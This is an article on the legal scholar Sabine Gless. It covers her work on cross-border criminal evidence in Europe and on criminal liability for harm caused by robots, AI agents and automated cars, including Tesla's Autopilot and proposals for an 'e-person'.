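# Sabine Gless: career and work on criminal law, robots and AI

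## From a German doctorate to the Basel chair: evidence across borders, 1992 to 2015

Sabine Gless (also spelled Gleß) has been professor of criminal law and criminal procedure at the University of Basel in Switzerland since 2005. She became known for her work on evidence that one country's authorities gather and another country's courts use. From about 2012 she turned to online crime, robots, automated driving and AI-generated evidence. The two fields are related because in both, a court has to judge a person on information that it did not see being produced and that the accused may be unable to test.

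### Training and first posts

Gless was a visiting scholar at Princeton University's Center of International Studies from 1992 to 1993, according to her Max Planck Institute profile, *Prof. Dr. Sabine Gless*. The earliest articles in the University of Basel's list of her publications, *Prof. Dr. Sabine Gless* (2026), date from 1994. The title of one, "Obrigkeit und Hurenwirt" (roughly "The authorities and the brothel-keeper"), suggests a link to her doctorate, which the University of Bonn awarded in 1997 for a dissertation on the regulation of prostitution in Germany. The dissertation was published as a book in 1999.

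She moved into European criminal law at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg, where she covered Europe and Switzerland. The University of Basel gives 1997 as the year she started at the institute, while the institute gives 1998. The states of the European Union were then building joint bodies such as Europol (the European police office) and OLAF (the anti-fraud office), and Gless wrote repeatedly about who supervises them. In 2001, she, Rainer Grote and Günter Heine edited two volumes on the judicial control of Europol.

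From 2001 to 2004 she held a Lise Meitner scholarship from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia for her habilitation, the post-doctoral thesis and examination that traditionally qualify a scholar for a professorship in German-speaking countries. In 2004 and 2005 she led the Freiburg institute's research group on Europe, a post under a programme for outstanding women academics. She completed the habilitation at the University of Münster in 2005 and took up the Basel chair the same year. The thesis won the prize of the Juristische Studiengesellschaft, a law society in Münster, and appeared in 2006 as a 473-page book, *Beweisrechtsgrundsätze einer grenzüberschreitenden Strafverfolgung* ("Principles of the law of evidence for cross-border prosecution").

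### A witness record that crosses a border

Police and courts may generally act only on their own state's territory. A German court that needs testimony from a witness in France therefore sends a request for mutual legal assistance, the procedure by which one state gathers evidence or takes other steps for a criminal case in another. French officials question the witness and send back a written record. Traditionally, they follow French procedure, on the principle *locus regit actum* (the place governs the act). In a convention of May 2000, the EU states agreed that, for requests among themselves, officials would instead follow the procedure of the requesting state.

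How a court can use the record depends on the kind of trial it conducts. In an adversarial trial, as in England or the United States, the prosecution and the defence present the evidence and test each other's witnesses, mainly by cross-examination, before a judge or jury new to the facts. In an inquisitorial trial, as in Germany, the court itself investigates. The judges know the file beforehand, call the witnesses and ask most of the questions. French trials are also inquisitorial, and French courts rely even more on the written file.

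Lawyers in both families also work with exclusionary rules, which bar a court from using certain evidence, usually because of how someone obtained it. A clear example is a confession obtained under torture. In *Heiligt der Zweck die Mittel?* ("Does the end justify the means?", 2007), Gless described these rules as limits on fact-finding for the sake of higher considerations, and noted that all modern legal systems accept such limits. The limits differ from country to country.

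Gless brings these differences together in a hypothetical case in *Die "Verkehrsfähigkeit von Beweisen" im Strafverfahren* (2003), an article on whether evidence can circulate between legal systems. Prosecutors in France, Germany and England are investigating the misuse of European subsidies. During the French judicial investigation, an official questions a witness and draws up a record. A French lawyer considers this good evidence because a professional wrote it down while the witness's memory was fresh, and the trial court may rely on it without hearing the witness again. An English lawyer considers it hearsay. Unless an exception applied, an English court at the time could consider what a person had perceived only if that person testified in court, under oath and open to cross-examination. If the English prosecutor reads out the French record, the accused has never faced the witness and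 cannot question them, even though no official in either country has broken that country's rules.

In *Grenzüberschreitende Beweissammlung* ("Gathering evidence across borders"), Gless (2013) referred back to the problem of her habilitation thesis, that the accused can end up in the worst of the possible worlds when a case crosses a border. Every system makes up for weak protection at one stage with stronger protection at another. If the investigation takes place abroad, a suspect may lose the strong protection that the home rules give at that stage, and then also miss the strong protection that the foreign system would have given at trial.

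German courts dealt with this pragmatically. They admitted foreign evidence even if the officials abroad had not met German requirements, and took the defects into account when deciding how much weight to give it. They excluded it only in exceptional cases. Gless sided with the critics of this practice, under which a defect that would keep evidence out of a purely German trial usually affected only how far the judge believed it if it came from abroad.

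### Why evidence does not travel like goods

The European Commission proposed a much simpler rule in a December 2001 discussion paper on a future European public prosecutor. In cases of suspected fraud against the Community's finances, every national court would have to admit any evidence that the authorities of another member state had gathered in accordance with their own law. The idea came from the single market, where goods lawfully made in one member state may be sold in the others because each state accepts the others' production rules as good enough. The Commission argued that traditional legal assistance is cumbersome and that the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all member states, supplies a common minimum standard.

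Gless replied in the 2003 article that evidence, unlike goods, is unfinished when it leaves the place where it was made. It is meant to help a court establish past facts reliably and fairly, and whether it can do so depends on the trial in which it is used. The French record illustrates the problem of reliability. On the only reading that fits the Commission's aim of smooth transfer, the English court would have to accept the record without applying the hearsay test, the safeguard on which English lawyers rely.

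A second example concerns what counts as evidence. An English suspect, negotiating with the prosecution, writes that he is ready to admit the fraud. His lawyer has told him that he risks nothing, because English courts will not normally use such an offer against him if the deal fails. The deal fails, and the file goes to Germany. In England the letter was a step in the proceedings, not evidence. But German exclusionary rules had developed in a system that traditionally did not let the parties agree on the facts, and Gless doubted that those rules offered any way to exclude the letter.

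The third example is about fairness. A French investigating judge lawfully taps a telephone, and a prosecutor in Düsseldorf wants to use the recordings against a man in Germany, where the suspected offence is not on the statutory list of crimes that justify a wiretap. Under the Commission's rule, the German court would have to use evidence that it could neither have gathered nor used under its own law. In effect, the French legislature's balance between privacy and prosecution would replace the German legislature's. French law had no such list, but it allowed only the investigating judge to order a tap. Using the recording in Germany would separate it from that French safeguard without applying the German one.

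Gless concluded that lawful gathering is not enough to make foreign evidence usable and, as a rule, is not required either. A court would also have to ask, at the least, whether the evidence could have been used in the country it came from, and then, case by case, what the rules on gathering it were meant to secure. She conceded that her few examples cover only parts of the problem. They don't show how often lawfully gathered evidence fails to serve its purpose, but one type of case in which it does is enough to refute an automatic rule that such evidence can be used.

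### The suspect on Lake Constance

By 2013 Gless could draw on a real judgment, *Stojkovic v France and Belgium* (2011), in which the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man whom Belgian officials had questioned without a lawyer for French proceedings. She adapted the facts into a hypothetical case set around Lake Constance. Austrian police arrest a suspected insider dealer in Bregenz after a chase across the lake. An Austrian prosecutor questions him with a German colleague present, and refuses to let his lawyer attend, although both the suspect and the German authorities have asked for it. The suspect talks, but later escapes, is caught in Zurich and goes on trial in Germany, where he says nothing. The question is whether the German court may use what he said in Bregenz.

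The three countries, which share a language, would treat the same interview differently:

| Country | Lawyer at the interview | Use of the record if the lawyer was kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | The prosecutor may exclude the lawyer to protect the investigation | Usable in principle |
| Switzerland | A right from the first police interview | In principle unusable |
| Germany | A right at every stage, with a higher bar for exclusion than in Austria | Unusable if the refusal was unlawful, under a Federal Court of Justice ruling of 1992 |

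For interviews abroad, though, German courts had long asked only whether the foreign officials followed their own law. Gless calls the problem with this "legal connotation" (*Rechtskonnotation*). Presenting evidence in court implies that it was obtained according to the rules, but a foreign record implies compliance with the foreign country's rules instead of the court's. None of the three countries had a general provision for dealing with this. Gless warned that "evidence shopping" could then gradually become evidence laundering, in which investigators gather material where protection is lax and use it where protection is strict.

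The Strasbourg court held in *Stojkovic* that the state that had kept the lawyer out and the state that had used the record were both responsible, although the complaint against Belgium came too late. Gless welcomed the ruling but pointed out that it does not resolve the conflict of rules, because a judge still does not know which state's procedure to apply.

Her other main article of that year, *Transnational Cooperation in Criminal Matters and the Guarantee of a Fair Trial* (Gless, 2013), extends her criticism from single pieces of evidence to the whole position of the defence. It examines equality of arms, the requirement that each side have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage. Gless saw many small encroachments on this principle rather than a dramatic break. Prosecutors in different countries now work in formal networks and can choose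 the best place to bring a case. Defence lawyers have nothing comparable, and their clients can fall into what she called a legal "black hole" between the protections that each country would have given separately. She proposed recognising equality of arms as a general principle of transnational criminal justice. Burić, another scholar of European criminal law, cites the article when making the same point about how hard it is for the defence to work across borders.

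### The view from below

In *Bird's-eye view and worm's-eye view*, Gless (2015) developed these complaints into a theory. She was responding to Neil Boister, a leading scholar of transnational criminal law, who defines the field through treaties in which states promise each other to punish conduct such as money laundering. Gless called this the bird's-eye view. She argued that the defendant, from a worm's-eye view, sees a patchwork of overlapping national powers to punish.

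Her example is a club on the Swiss–German border whose members swap recordings of local songs. Swiss law permitted downloading copyrighted music for personal use, but in Germany it was a crime, and hiding the proceeds of a copyright offence could also amount to money laundering there. The Swiss authorities may decline to prosecute because nobody has broken Swiss law, but German prosecutors can still go ahead. In a footnote, Gless mentions an odd solution: the Swiss could open proceedings and formally close them, which might protect the members from prosecution in Germany under *ne bis in idem*, the rule against trying a person twice for the same act.

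She proposed a coordination scheme, common to the cooperating states, that settles which of them may prosecute and protects the defendant's position throughout. She based it on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules, which either apply or do not, and principles, which give a direction without dictating the result. If a Swiss rule and a German rule conflict, one has to go back to a principle behind both, in this case legal certainty. To find such principles, she recommended both comparing national laws and reasoning from the purpose of a just cross-border trial. Comparison ties the result to what states accept, but counting how many states follow a pattern does not show whether it should prevail. Reasoning from purpose can produce something better than existing law, but it may persuade only the person doing the reasoning. A cross-border *ne bis in idem* developed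 this way would go further than any national version, since it would have to prevent parallel prosecutions as well as second ones.

The difficulty lies in the last step, because a rule that German law always prevails would give the music swappers as much certainty as a rule that Swiss law always does. Gless acknowledged, with Dworkin, that principles do not specify their own consequences, and her article does not name the state whose law should prevail. Her position is also closer to Boister's than the two metaphors suggest. As she noted, he too wants legality and human rights to govern the field, and she described her view as continuous with his.

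### The case for mutual recognition

Many lawyers and governments wanted fewer conditions. Under mutual recognition, the authorities of one EU state carry out the judicial decisions of another with few questions asked. This addresses a serious concern, because offenders cross borders more easily than investigators do, and when a suspect benefits from slow paperwork, victims are left without a trial. The German courts also have a sensible reason for their practice, since an Austrian official can hardly be expected to know and apply German procedure. *Transnational Law Enforcement Cooperation* points out that the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly accepted the complexities of cooperation as a reason to soften the effect of fundamental rights.

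Others tried to reconcile cooperation with individual rights. In *Transnational cooperation in criminal matters and the safeguarding of human rights*, Van Hoek and Luchtman (2005) asked how states could counter the risks of a system built on mutual trust without undermining cooperation. In *Transnational Criminal Proceedings, Witness Evidence and Confrontation*, Bachmaier Winter (2013) argued that Europe needs new models of judicial cooperation to fight organised crime efficiently without sacrificing individual rights.

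Of the arguments for free circulation, the common minimum standard seems the weakest. Such a standard sets limits on what any state may do, but it doesn't establish whether a record that is trustworthy as part of a French procedure remains so in an English one. The efficiency argument is harder to dismiss, and neither side had the figures to settle it. Gless objected that the Commission had offered no empirical proof that legal assistance was too slow, but her own case rested on constructed examples and individual judgments. EU legislation has since both eased cooperation between states and strengthened defence rights. The European Arrest Warrant had already made surrender between member states almost automatic, and a European Investigation Order for evidence followed in 2014. Between 2010 and 2013 the EU also adopted directives on interpretation, information for suspects and access to a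 lawyer, which partly address her complaint about the defence.

### Standing in the field

Practitioners are most likely to know Gless from the standard German commentary on international legal assistance in criminal matters, known by the names of its founders, Wolfgang Schomburg and Otto Lagodny. She reviewed its third edition in 1999 and was a co-author by the fourth, in 2006. Her contributions included the part on EU law, which runs to almost 500 pages. She is the first-named editor of the sixth edition, published in 2020. Her textbook *Internationales Strafrecht*, on international criminal law for students and practitioners, appeared in 2011 and reached a third edition in 2021. She also comments on the exclusionary rules of the Swiss Code of Criminal Procedure in the *Basler Kommentar*, a reference work for courts and lawyers, and wrote the chapter on access to foreign evidence, witnesses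 and suspects in the *Oxford Handbook of Criminal Process* (2019).

A separate comparative project on exclusionary rules ran from 2015 to 2017 and led to *Do Exclusionary Rules Ensure a Fair Trial?*, an open-access volume that Gless edited with Thomas Richter in 2019. In the closing chapter, she and Laura Macula ask whether it is time to change the rules. By then, Gless was also raising that question about homes and cars that record the people in them.

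## Who is to blame when a robot causes harm: the work on intelligent agents from 2012

Gless became interested in robots through internet law. She published an article on online prosecution in 2012, one on criminal product liability in 2013 and one on Bitcoin in 2015. In *Who should be punished if a child is run over*, an interview by Hafner (2016) for the University of Basel's magazine *Uni Nova*, she said that "my eyes were opened by questions from computer science students" at her lecture on internet law. Many computer scientists expected that people would soon deal with countless machines that act on their own. The law would not hold these machines responsible, and Gless wanted to know who would be responsible when something went wrong.

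Gless started from the product liability article. A manufacturer may lawfully sell a product that carries some risk, but it then has what Gless called a dormant duty to act, which becomes active when reports of harm arrive.

### Autocomplete and the self-driving car

She took up learning machines with Thomas Weigend, a professor of criminal law at Cologne. Their paper *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht* ("Intelligent agents and the criminal law"; Gleß and Weigend 2014) begins with a dispute about Google. The wife of a former German president had taken legal action because the search box completed her name with terms such as "prostitution" and "escort service". The autocomplete function had derived these terms from other people's searches, without anyone at Google choosing them. A newspaper concluded that the algorithm was to blame, but German courts, Gless told Hafner, required Google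 to block suggestions that violate a person's rights so that the libel would not be repeated.

Gless uses the term "intelligent agent" for a machine or program that learns from data and acts without a human deciding each step. Autocomplete is a simple example. A robot lawnmower does not qualify, because it processes sensor data by fixed rules set by its developer. An intelligent agent finds patterns in its data, reacts to them and stores the results for later decisions. Its developer cannot predict with certainty what it will do or fully reconstruct afterwards why it did it. Gless and Weigend thought this loss of control came with the machine's usefulness, because people want it to handle situations that nobody has planned for.

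Two years later they developed the argument in English with Emily Silverman, a researcher at Gless's former institute in Freiburg. *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend 2016) added a comparison with the United States and concentrated on self-driving cars. In one of its cases, a car runs over a small child because its sensors fail to identify the child as human. The three asked whether criminal law can blame the car itself or the people behind it, and largely left aside how far a person on board may rely on the car. They chose German law as the hard test, reasoning that if robot liability could fit a system that does not even recognise criminal liability of corporations, it could fit anywhere.

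### Whether a court could punish the car

Punishing non-humans has a long history. Gleß and Weigend recount that a court in Basel sentenced a cockerel to death in 1474 for laying an egg from which a basilisk was supposed to hatch. Modern criminal law, however, requires an act, a culpable defendant, and a punishment that means something to whoever receives it.

Whether the car performed an act when it drove into the child depends on the definition of an act. On a thin definition, an act is any physical movement that another agent has not conclusively determined, which includes the movements of a car that steers itself. Many German theorists also require a will that pursues a purpose. The car can choose a lane or a speed, but it did not set its own goal and is unaware of what its movements mean for other people. Gless and her colleagues left the choice between the definitions open because they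 saw culpability as a bigger obstacle.

German criminal law allows punishment only when a person is personally to blame, a requirement called culpability. In a leading 1952 judgment, the Federal Court of Justice held that adults deserve blame when they break the law because they are capable of free moral self-determination and can choose right over wrong. The car could not have made such a decision about the child. Some brain researchers have questioned whether humans decide freely either, but the authors answered that social life, including the law, assumes that they do.

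Some German scholars explain culpability without free will. On their functional theory, a conviction is meant to restore public trust in the rule that the offender broke, and society attributes culpability for that purpose. Gless and colleagues argued that this theory does not make machines culpable either, although it seems easier to apply to them. Only someone who can take part in an argument about rules, they reasoned, can call a rule into question. Society restrains young children and severely ill people when they are dangerous, without treating them as culpable, and it could do the same with the car.

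In their 2014 article, Gleß and Weigend test this reply with the example of a delivery drone that loses points whenever it flies low over a hospital and so learns to take other routes. If the drone still flew over two hospitals to save time, society could in theory attribute culpability to it. They thought this would make sense only if the points did for the drone what ethical self-assessment does for a person, and that programming such ethical decisions was still a long way off.

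Punishment would not affect the car either. Its owner or a fund would have to pay any fine. Scrapping the car would not punish it, though it might look like an execution to onlookers, because the car has no will to live and could not connect its destruction with what happened to the child. Corporations can't feel punishment either, yet American courts have been convicting them for more than a century. But a fine on a corporation affects the shareholders and managers who have a stake in its money. Gleß and Weigend saw no need to punish people indirectly through a robot, because prosecuting the people behind the machine for their own part in the harm is just as effective.

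The authors limited these conclusions to the machines of their time. If robots one day became able to feel the effects of a penalty, they wrote, "it might well make sense to consider punishing robots". This follows from their argument, which rests on what machines lack. The idea would be hard to apply in practice, since the article gives courts no test for telling a machine that has a conscience from one that only behaves as if it did.

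### When the operator is negligent

If the car cannot be held responsible for the child's injuries, the operator might be. The 2016 article uses "operator" to mean the producer, programmer and owner collectively. A programmer who deliberately made the car hit people would be guilty of an intentional crime, with the car as the tool. The more realistic charge is negligence, which in German law requires that the harm is attributable to the operator, and that the operator could have foreseen it and failed to take the care needed to prevent it.

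The unpredictability of a learning machine supports two opposite conclusions about foreseeability. The operator can argue that nobody could have predicted the error because the car was acting on its own, but accepting this argument would rule out almost every conviction. A prosecutor can argue that anyone who releases a self-teaching car knows it will eventually make an error, and can therefore foresee any harm it may do. Accepting that argument would come close to strict liability (liability without fault).

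Gless and colleagues compared the operator of an unpredictable car to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. If the tiger kills someone in the street, the manager cannot plead that tigers are wild and beyond control, because that danger was the reason for keeping it locked up. Similarly, the operator cannot plead that the car is unpredictable, because its unpredictability is the reason the operator has duties of care. Foreseeability is then hardly ever in doubt, and the case depends on whether the operator was careful enough.

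German courts have largely taken the standard of care from civil product liability. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must make sure it meets current scientific and technical standards and has passed adequate tests. After that, the manufacturer must monitor customer feedback, respond at once to reports of harm, issue warnings and, if necessary, recall the product or stop selling it. A manufacturer that had never tested its car with small pedestrians would presumably breach its duties before sale. If it had tested properly but ignored later reports of near misses with children, it would breach its duty to monitor the product, and the charge could even be intentional injury if those in charge knew of the risk. American law is broadly similar, but criminal negligence there requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, and courts have repeatedly refused to make manufacturers update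 products after sale.

But the tiger comparison implies a stricter duty than the authors want. The zoo manager must keep the cage shut. A car maker with the same duty could not sell self-driving cars at all, however well it had tested them, because some risk to children would always remain.

### Three ways to limit liability

Gless and colleagues wanted to avoid that result. Traffic accidents killed 3,377 people on German roads in 2014, and human failure caused most accidents. If self-driving cars reduced the total and gave elderly and disabled people more mobility, it would be unfair to hold the operator alone criminally responsible for the remaining harm. Gless and colleagues examined three ways of limiting the operator's responsibility.

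One argument starts from the rule that a later, autonomous act by someone else can break the link between a careless person and the result. If a negligent driver injures a man who then dies in hospital because an arsonist sets fire to the building, the law may not attribute the death to the driver, although the man would not have been there without the accident. By analogy, the car's own "decision" would come between the manufacturer and the harm to the child. The authors rejected this argument for two reasons. What looks like a quirk of the car may result from careless programming. And since the car cannot be punished, there would be a responsibility gap, in which neither the machine nor any human can be held responsible for serious harm.

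Another possibility is to treat the accident as part of the normal risk of life. If someone persuades a friend to walk in the forest and a falling tree kills the friend, the law does not attribute the death to whoever suggested the walk. Gless and colleagues thought that people had arguably come to accept the privacy risks of search engines in this way, but that a self-driving car was still an exceptional danger in 2016. They therefore thought the argument would apply only once such cars become an everyday part of traffic. From then on, the operator would be responsible only for preventable errors in construction, programming or operation.

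Until then, they proposed reducing the duty of care. Operators of at least some robots would fulfil it by using the best available knowledge and technology to make, program, test and monitor them. If a new car malfunctioned in isolated cases for unknown reasons, the producer would have to look for the cause and reprogram the car, or take it off the market if that failed. If a manufacturer had done all this and the car still failed to recognise a child because of something it had taught itself, the child would be the victim of a risk that society has accepted, and nobody would have committed a crime.

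The acceptable level of risk depends on how a machine's social benefit compares with the harm it can do, so toys would have to meet a stricter standard than cars. In 2014, Gleß and Weigend had given the example of a car that, in rare cases, stops suddenly in a situation nobody planned for, a fault much easier to accept than failing to detect a child. They also preferred that a statute or regulation set the permitted risk for each type of machine. This is more laborious than a flexible general clause, but it gives operators clearer rules and leaves the trade-off to a democratic process. The 2016 article ends less definitely, with the remark that each society must decide for itself.

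### The accident that nobody answers for

The authors rejected the intervening-actor argument partly because it would leave a responsibility gap, but their own proposal also leaves one whenever the operator has been careful. Their gap is smaller, because the rejected argument would also protect careless manufacturers. But the difference matters to the child's parents only if someone was careless.

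Civil law can provide compensation, and Gless and Weigend suggested insurance or strict civil liability. But Gless told Hafner that when someone has died, society will not accept damages alone. In the same interview, she compared the situation to that of a ski instructor who assesses the avalanche risk carefully and still loses a student. People do not necessarily blame the instructor. The difference, she said, is that with a robot people consciously give a machine the power to make decisions that could cause damage. In her articles, she does not fully reconcile these remarks with the proposal.

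A further problem with weighing the total good against the total harm is that it assumes the victims are random. If self-driving cars made the roads safer overall but recognised small children less reliably than adults, children would bear a disproportionate share of the remaining risk. The proposal would need an additional rule for such cases, for example that a new car must not increase the danger to any identifiable group.

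Fateh-Moghadam (2019), a Basel colleague of Gless, gave the best defence of not punishing a careful manufacturer. He argued in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht* ("Responsibility for innovation in criminal law") that a person who takes a permitted risk has not disappointed any legal expectation, so there is no broken rule for a conviction to reaffirm. Strict liability would therefore be alien to criminal law. On this view, acquitting a careful manufacturer is a normal result of the negligence rules.

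He also thought that the ordinary rules of negligence cover more cases than much of the debate suggests. Developers can make identifiable mistakes when they build the model, choose the training data and check that the results are safe. If the car had learned from data with hardly any small children in it, for instance, its failure would be a production fault recognisable from the outset, and the manufacturer could not blame it on unpredictable learning. This seems right, and it means there are fewer accidents for which nobody is to blame.

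Proof may be the greater difficulty. A court must also find that careful programming would have prevented the accident, which is hard to establish for a system whose workings nobody can fully explain. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf proposed dropping this requirement when someone markets a dangerous AI system without adequate safeguards and harm follows. Fateh-Moghadam objected that the same difficulty often arises in the prosecution of doctors, where nobody regards the resulting gaps in liability as intolerable.

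Weigend later considered corporate liability in *Forms of Robot Liability*, a chapter in *Human–Robot Interaction in Law and Its Narratives* (2024), a Cambridge volume that Gless edited with Helena Whalen-Bridge. The book covers both blame and procedure, including the liability of programmers, the control of self-driving cars and robot testimony. Weigend pointed out that many people in different firms contribute to a robot, so it may be impossible to find the one who caused a defect. He argued that legal systems that already punish corporations can in principle also punish a corporation for harm done by robots that it controls and that operate for its benefit.

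He conceded that corporate criminal liability is based more on pragmatism than on consistent theory. Critics object that the fine falls on shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong. A German bill on the subject failed in 2021. In the child's case, corporate liability would help most if somebody in the company had been careless and the prosecution could not find out who. If everyone had been careful, convicting the company would be open to Fateh-Moghadam's objection to punishing permitted risks, unless the court could point to a failure in how the company was organised.

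### The "e-person"

An alternative is to make the machine a legal person. The European Parliament raised this option in a report of January 2017, but the European Commission did not include it in its 2021 proposal for an AI Act. Gless (2017), in *Von der Verantwortung einer E-Person* ("On the responsibility of an e-person"), considered what it would mean for criminal law. Her example is a self-driving taxi. For six months, hurried passengers have given it poor ratings, and no child has ever run out in front of it, so it learns to put speed before attention to a child playing at the roadside, and one day the child steps into the road.

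Gless argued that the taxi is not an offender, even though it has learned something wrong. Drawing on philosophers from Locke to Hannah Arendt, she held that an offender must be able to examine their own will morally. A person who wants chocolate can ask whether it would be better not to want it, whereas the taxi only measures how well it has carried out its task. Criminal liability would probably also require a general understanding of what is forbidden, beyond the narrow field the machine was built for. Civil law might well reach a different answer, since it is more concerned with who can pay and with giving producers and users the right incentives.

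Gless imagined possible sanctions. A car that habitually broke traffic rules could be sent for driver training or taken off the road. She wrote the article for the seventieth birthday of the legal philosopher Kurt Seelmann, and ended it with a draft rule he had written half in jest for offences by an e-person that could not be attributed to any human or company. The penalty would be a lifelong electronic pillory or, in less serious cases, a power cut of up to a week. Gless herself concluded that an offender must understand that they have done wrong and are being punished for it. She returned to the subject in a 2024 chapter, "Personality and guilt of AI systems – What if?".

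Weigend considered Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder's case for robot responsibility probably the most sophisticated so far. They argue that people may one day experience robots as equals and expect them to follow rules, and that criminal law would then need to respond when a robot broke one. Weigend granted that nobody can disprove such a prediction, but thought it unlikely from today's standpoint.

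Most German scholars still agree with Gless and Weigend on this point. *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, a review by Spilgies (2026) in the criminal policy journal *KriPoZ*, reports the prevailing opinion that AI should not be criminally liable, either under current law or after a reform. Spilgies counts a 2025 book by Simmler among the works that take this view. Recent dissenters include Quarck, whose prize-winning Kiel dissertation argues that future human-level AI should be punished as an e-person because a responsibility gap is legally unacceptable.

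Spilgies replies that Quarck assumes what he needs to prove, because an unpunished accident weakens trust in the law only if people already regard the machine as capable of defying a rule, and at present they do not. He adds that Quarck does not address several scholars' doubts about whether the gap exists. Those doubts also affect the 2014 and 2016 articles, which used the gap as a reason to keep the operator liable. But the articles' case against the operator's excuse would hold even without the gap, because the zoo manager is at fault for opening the cage whether or not anyone could punish the tiger.

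## Automated driving: what the person in the car must still do, 2016 to 2026

The 2016 article on robots and blame mostly left out the person in the car. Most automated cars still need a human some of the time, so in the same year Gless asked how far that person may rely on the car and when they must take over.

What the driver must still do depends on how much the car can do. In 2014, a round table at the German transport ministry distinguished three levels. In a partly automated car, the driver must watch the system constantly and be ready to take over at any moment. In a highly automated car, the driver may stop watching, and the system warns the driver early enough to take over. A fully automated car can bring itself to a safe state in any situation, so nobody has to watch it. These levels correspond roughly to levels 2, 3 and 4 on the international scale now in use. High automation is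 the hardest for the law, because the driver may look away but must still be able to take over.

### "My car was speeding, not me"

Gless's chapter of this title appeared in *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* (2016), a volume she edited with Kurt Seelmann. It begins with an accident in Florida in May 2016. The driver of a Tesla on Autopilot died when the car drove into a lorry's white trailer without braking, possibly because the system could not tell the trailer from the bright sky. Tesla pointed out that this was the first death in 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one every 94 million miles in ordinary American traffic, but a single death is far too little evidence for such a comparison.

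Eric Hilgendorf had called the driver's position a "control dilemma" because car makers invite drivers to relax while the law expects them to stay in control. Gless thought the dilemma really belonged to the legislature, which had to decide who should bear the risk.

A prosecutor could use the foreseeability argument against drivers as well as robot makers, since anyone who switches on an autopilot knows that it can fail. If courts accepted the argument, drivers would be held responsible for every malfunction. Gless objected that no human can correct every error before it causes harm, since a driver cannot know in advance whether the car will misread a dirty road sign. She suggested limiting drivers' duties to switching on the autopilot only if they have no reason to doubt that it works, staying ready to respond to a warning, and intervening at once if they notice a danger.

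German law finds fault when someone takes on a task they cannot manage, such as a doctor who attempts a treatment without the necessary training. Gless thought this rule did not fit a driver who switches on an autopilot, although a prosecutor might argue that switching it on was itself such a fault. A properly trained doctor could have carried out the treatment, but nobody can check an autopilot's decisions as it makes them, and the technology is meant to make such checks unnecessary.

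The defence in the title goes further, because it treats the harm as the car's doing. Gless tested it with the example of a man who regularly lends his vintage car to a diplomat. The diplomat has always driven well, but one day accelerates and runs over and kills a neighbour. The death is the diplomat's doing, even if immunity prevents a trial. So the fact that no court can punish an autopilot does not defeat the defence. The more serious obstacle is that an autopilot has no will of its own.

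Gless was not entirely satisfied with this distinction. She imagined a manufacturer that puts an android called Harry behind a second steering wheel. If Harry suddenly accelerated towards an old man crossing the road, people would probably blame Harry, even though he is only the same program with a face added. But the defence might not clear the driver, because under the prevailing German view two people can be independently liable for the same death.

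Gless concluded that drivers would bear the risk as long as the law required them to keep control. If the law let them hand over control, it would have to treat some unpredictable reactions by the car as a permitted risk, because requiring drivers to prevent every error would amount to a ban. In her view, whoever controlled the software should then take on the corresponding responsibility.

This argument fits highly automated cars better than the Florida accident. Tesla told its drivers to remain in control, which by the round table's definitions made the car only partly automated. The driver therefore clearly had a duty to watch the road. The harder question was whether a manufacturer may sell a system that tempts people to neglect that duty.

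### What the manufacturer owes the driver

Gless and Ruth Janal, then a law professor at the Free University of Berlin, argued in *Hochautomatisiertes und autonomes Autofahren* (2016) that if an autopilot still needs supervision, the manufacturer must do more than put a warning in the instructions. It must build in checks that the driver's hands are on the wheel and their attention is on the road. If the car can drive unsupervised for a time, it must call the driver back clearly, and may have to brake if the driver does not respond. These are civil-law duties, but they are also relevant to the standard of care in criminal cases.

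The driver is to blame only for their own mistakes, or for a fault in the machine that they noticed or should have noticed. Such mistakes include ignoring the signal to take over and installing unauthorised software that removes the car's restrictions. Gless and Janal also expected that a driver might one day be negligent for steering by hand when the autopilot would have been safer.

They used "operator" in a narrower sense than the 2016 article on robots, to mean whoever takes legal and technical responsibility for keeping the control system working, including its updates and the data it receives from outside. The operator could be the car maker or a separate software company. An official permit would not protect an operator who recognised a specific danger. For example, if driverless cars on the A9 motorway could not cope with heavy traffic where the lanes narrow at the Hermsdorf junction,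 they would have to be taken off the road.

Gless and Janal wanted to retain the German rule that a car's keeper (the person who runs it at their own expense) must compensate victims even when not at fault. An injured pedestrian can claim without proving what went wrong, and the keeper's insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer or operator. To make that recovery easier, they proposed that the law presume a product defect whenever an automated car breaks traffic rules. They also considered it plausible to make the operator liable without fault for defects, including those caused by its programmers and data suppliers.

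### Cars that change after they are sold

Three years later, Gless and her Basel colleague Wolfgang Wohlers examined a problem with how product liability separates the manufacturer's duties before a product goes on sale from the duty to monitor it afterwards. In *Strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit für «smarte» Produkte* (2019), they pointed out that this separation works for leather spray but less well for a car that receives software updates and exchanges data with other cars. They called the result "foreseeable unforeseeability", meaning that the manufacturer knows the car will sometimes react unexpectedly, but not when or how.

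One of their examples is a lane-keeping assistant that has learned to recognise the yellow-orange markings at roadworks. It passes every test, but in direct sunlight it mistakes patches of asphalt for markings and leaves its lane. The manufacturer may discover the fault only after several accidents.

On manufacturers' liability, they took the same middle position as Gless's earlier articles and again wanted the legislature to define the required care, at least in outline. They also argued, as those articles had not, that cars that learn individually while driving should not be allowed on public roads. Manufacturers should instead collect data from traffic, evaluate it and send out tested improvements as updates. This would remove one source of unpredictability, although a fault in an update could reach every car at once.

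The driver would be liable only for handing over control when that was wrong or taking it back too late. *Strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit für autonomes Fahren* (2018), a Swiss article, similarly proposes that drivers' duties shrink as automation increases and disappear in fully autonomous cars. It compares the technology to glasses, which the law already accepts as a way of reducing risk. The comparison is less helpful for highly automated cars, which, unlike glasses, can require the user to take over the task.

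### A driver who reacts too late

Suppose a highly automated car approaches roadworks on a motorway and cannot detect the lane markings. It sounds a warning that gives the driver ten seconds to take over. The driver finishes a text message first and takes the wheel after fourteen seconds. By then the car has left its lane and injured a road worker.

Under Gless's approach, the driver did nothing wrong by texting before the warning. The breach was the four-second delay after the deadline, which could lead to a conviction for negligently causing bodily harm. The prosecution would also have to show that a timely reaction would have prevented the injury. If the car had hit the worker two seconds after the warning, the driver's later delay would not have caused the injury.

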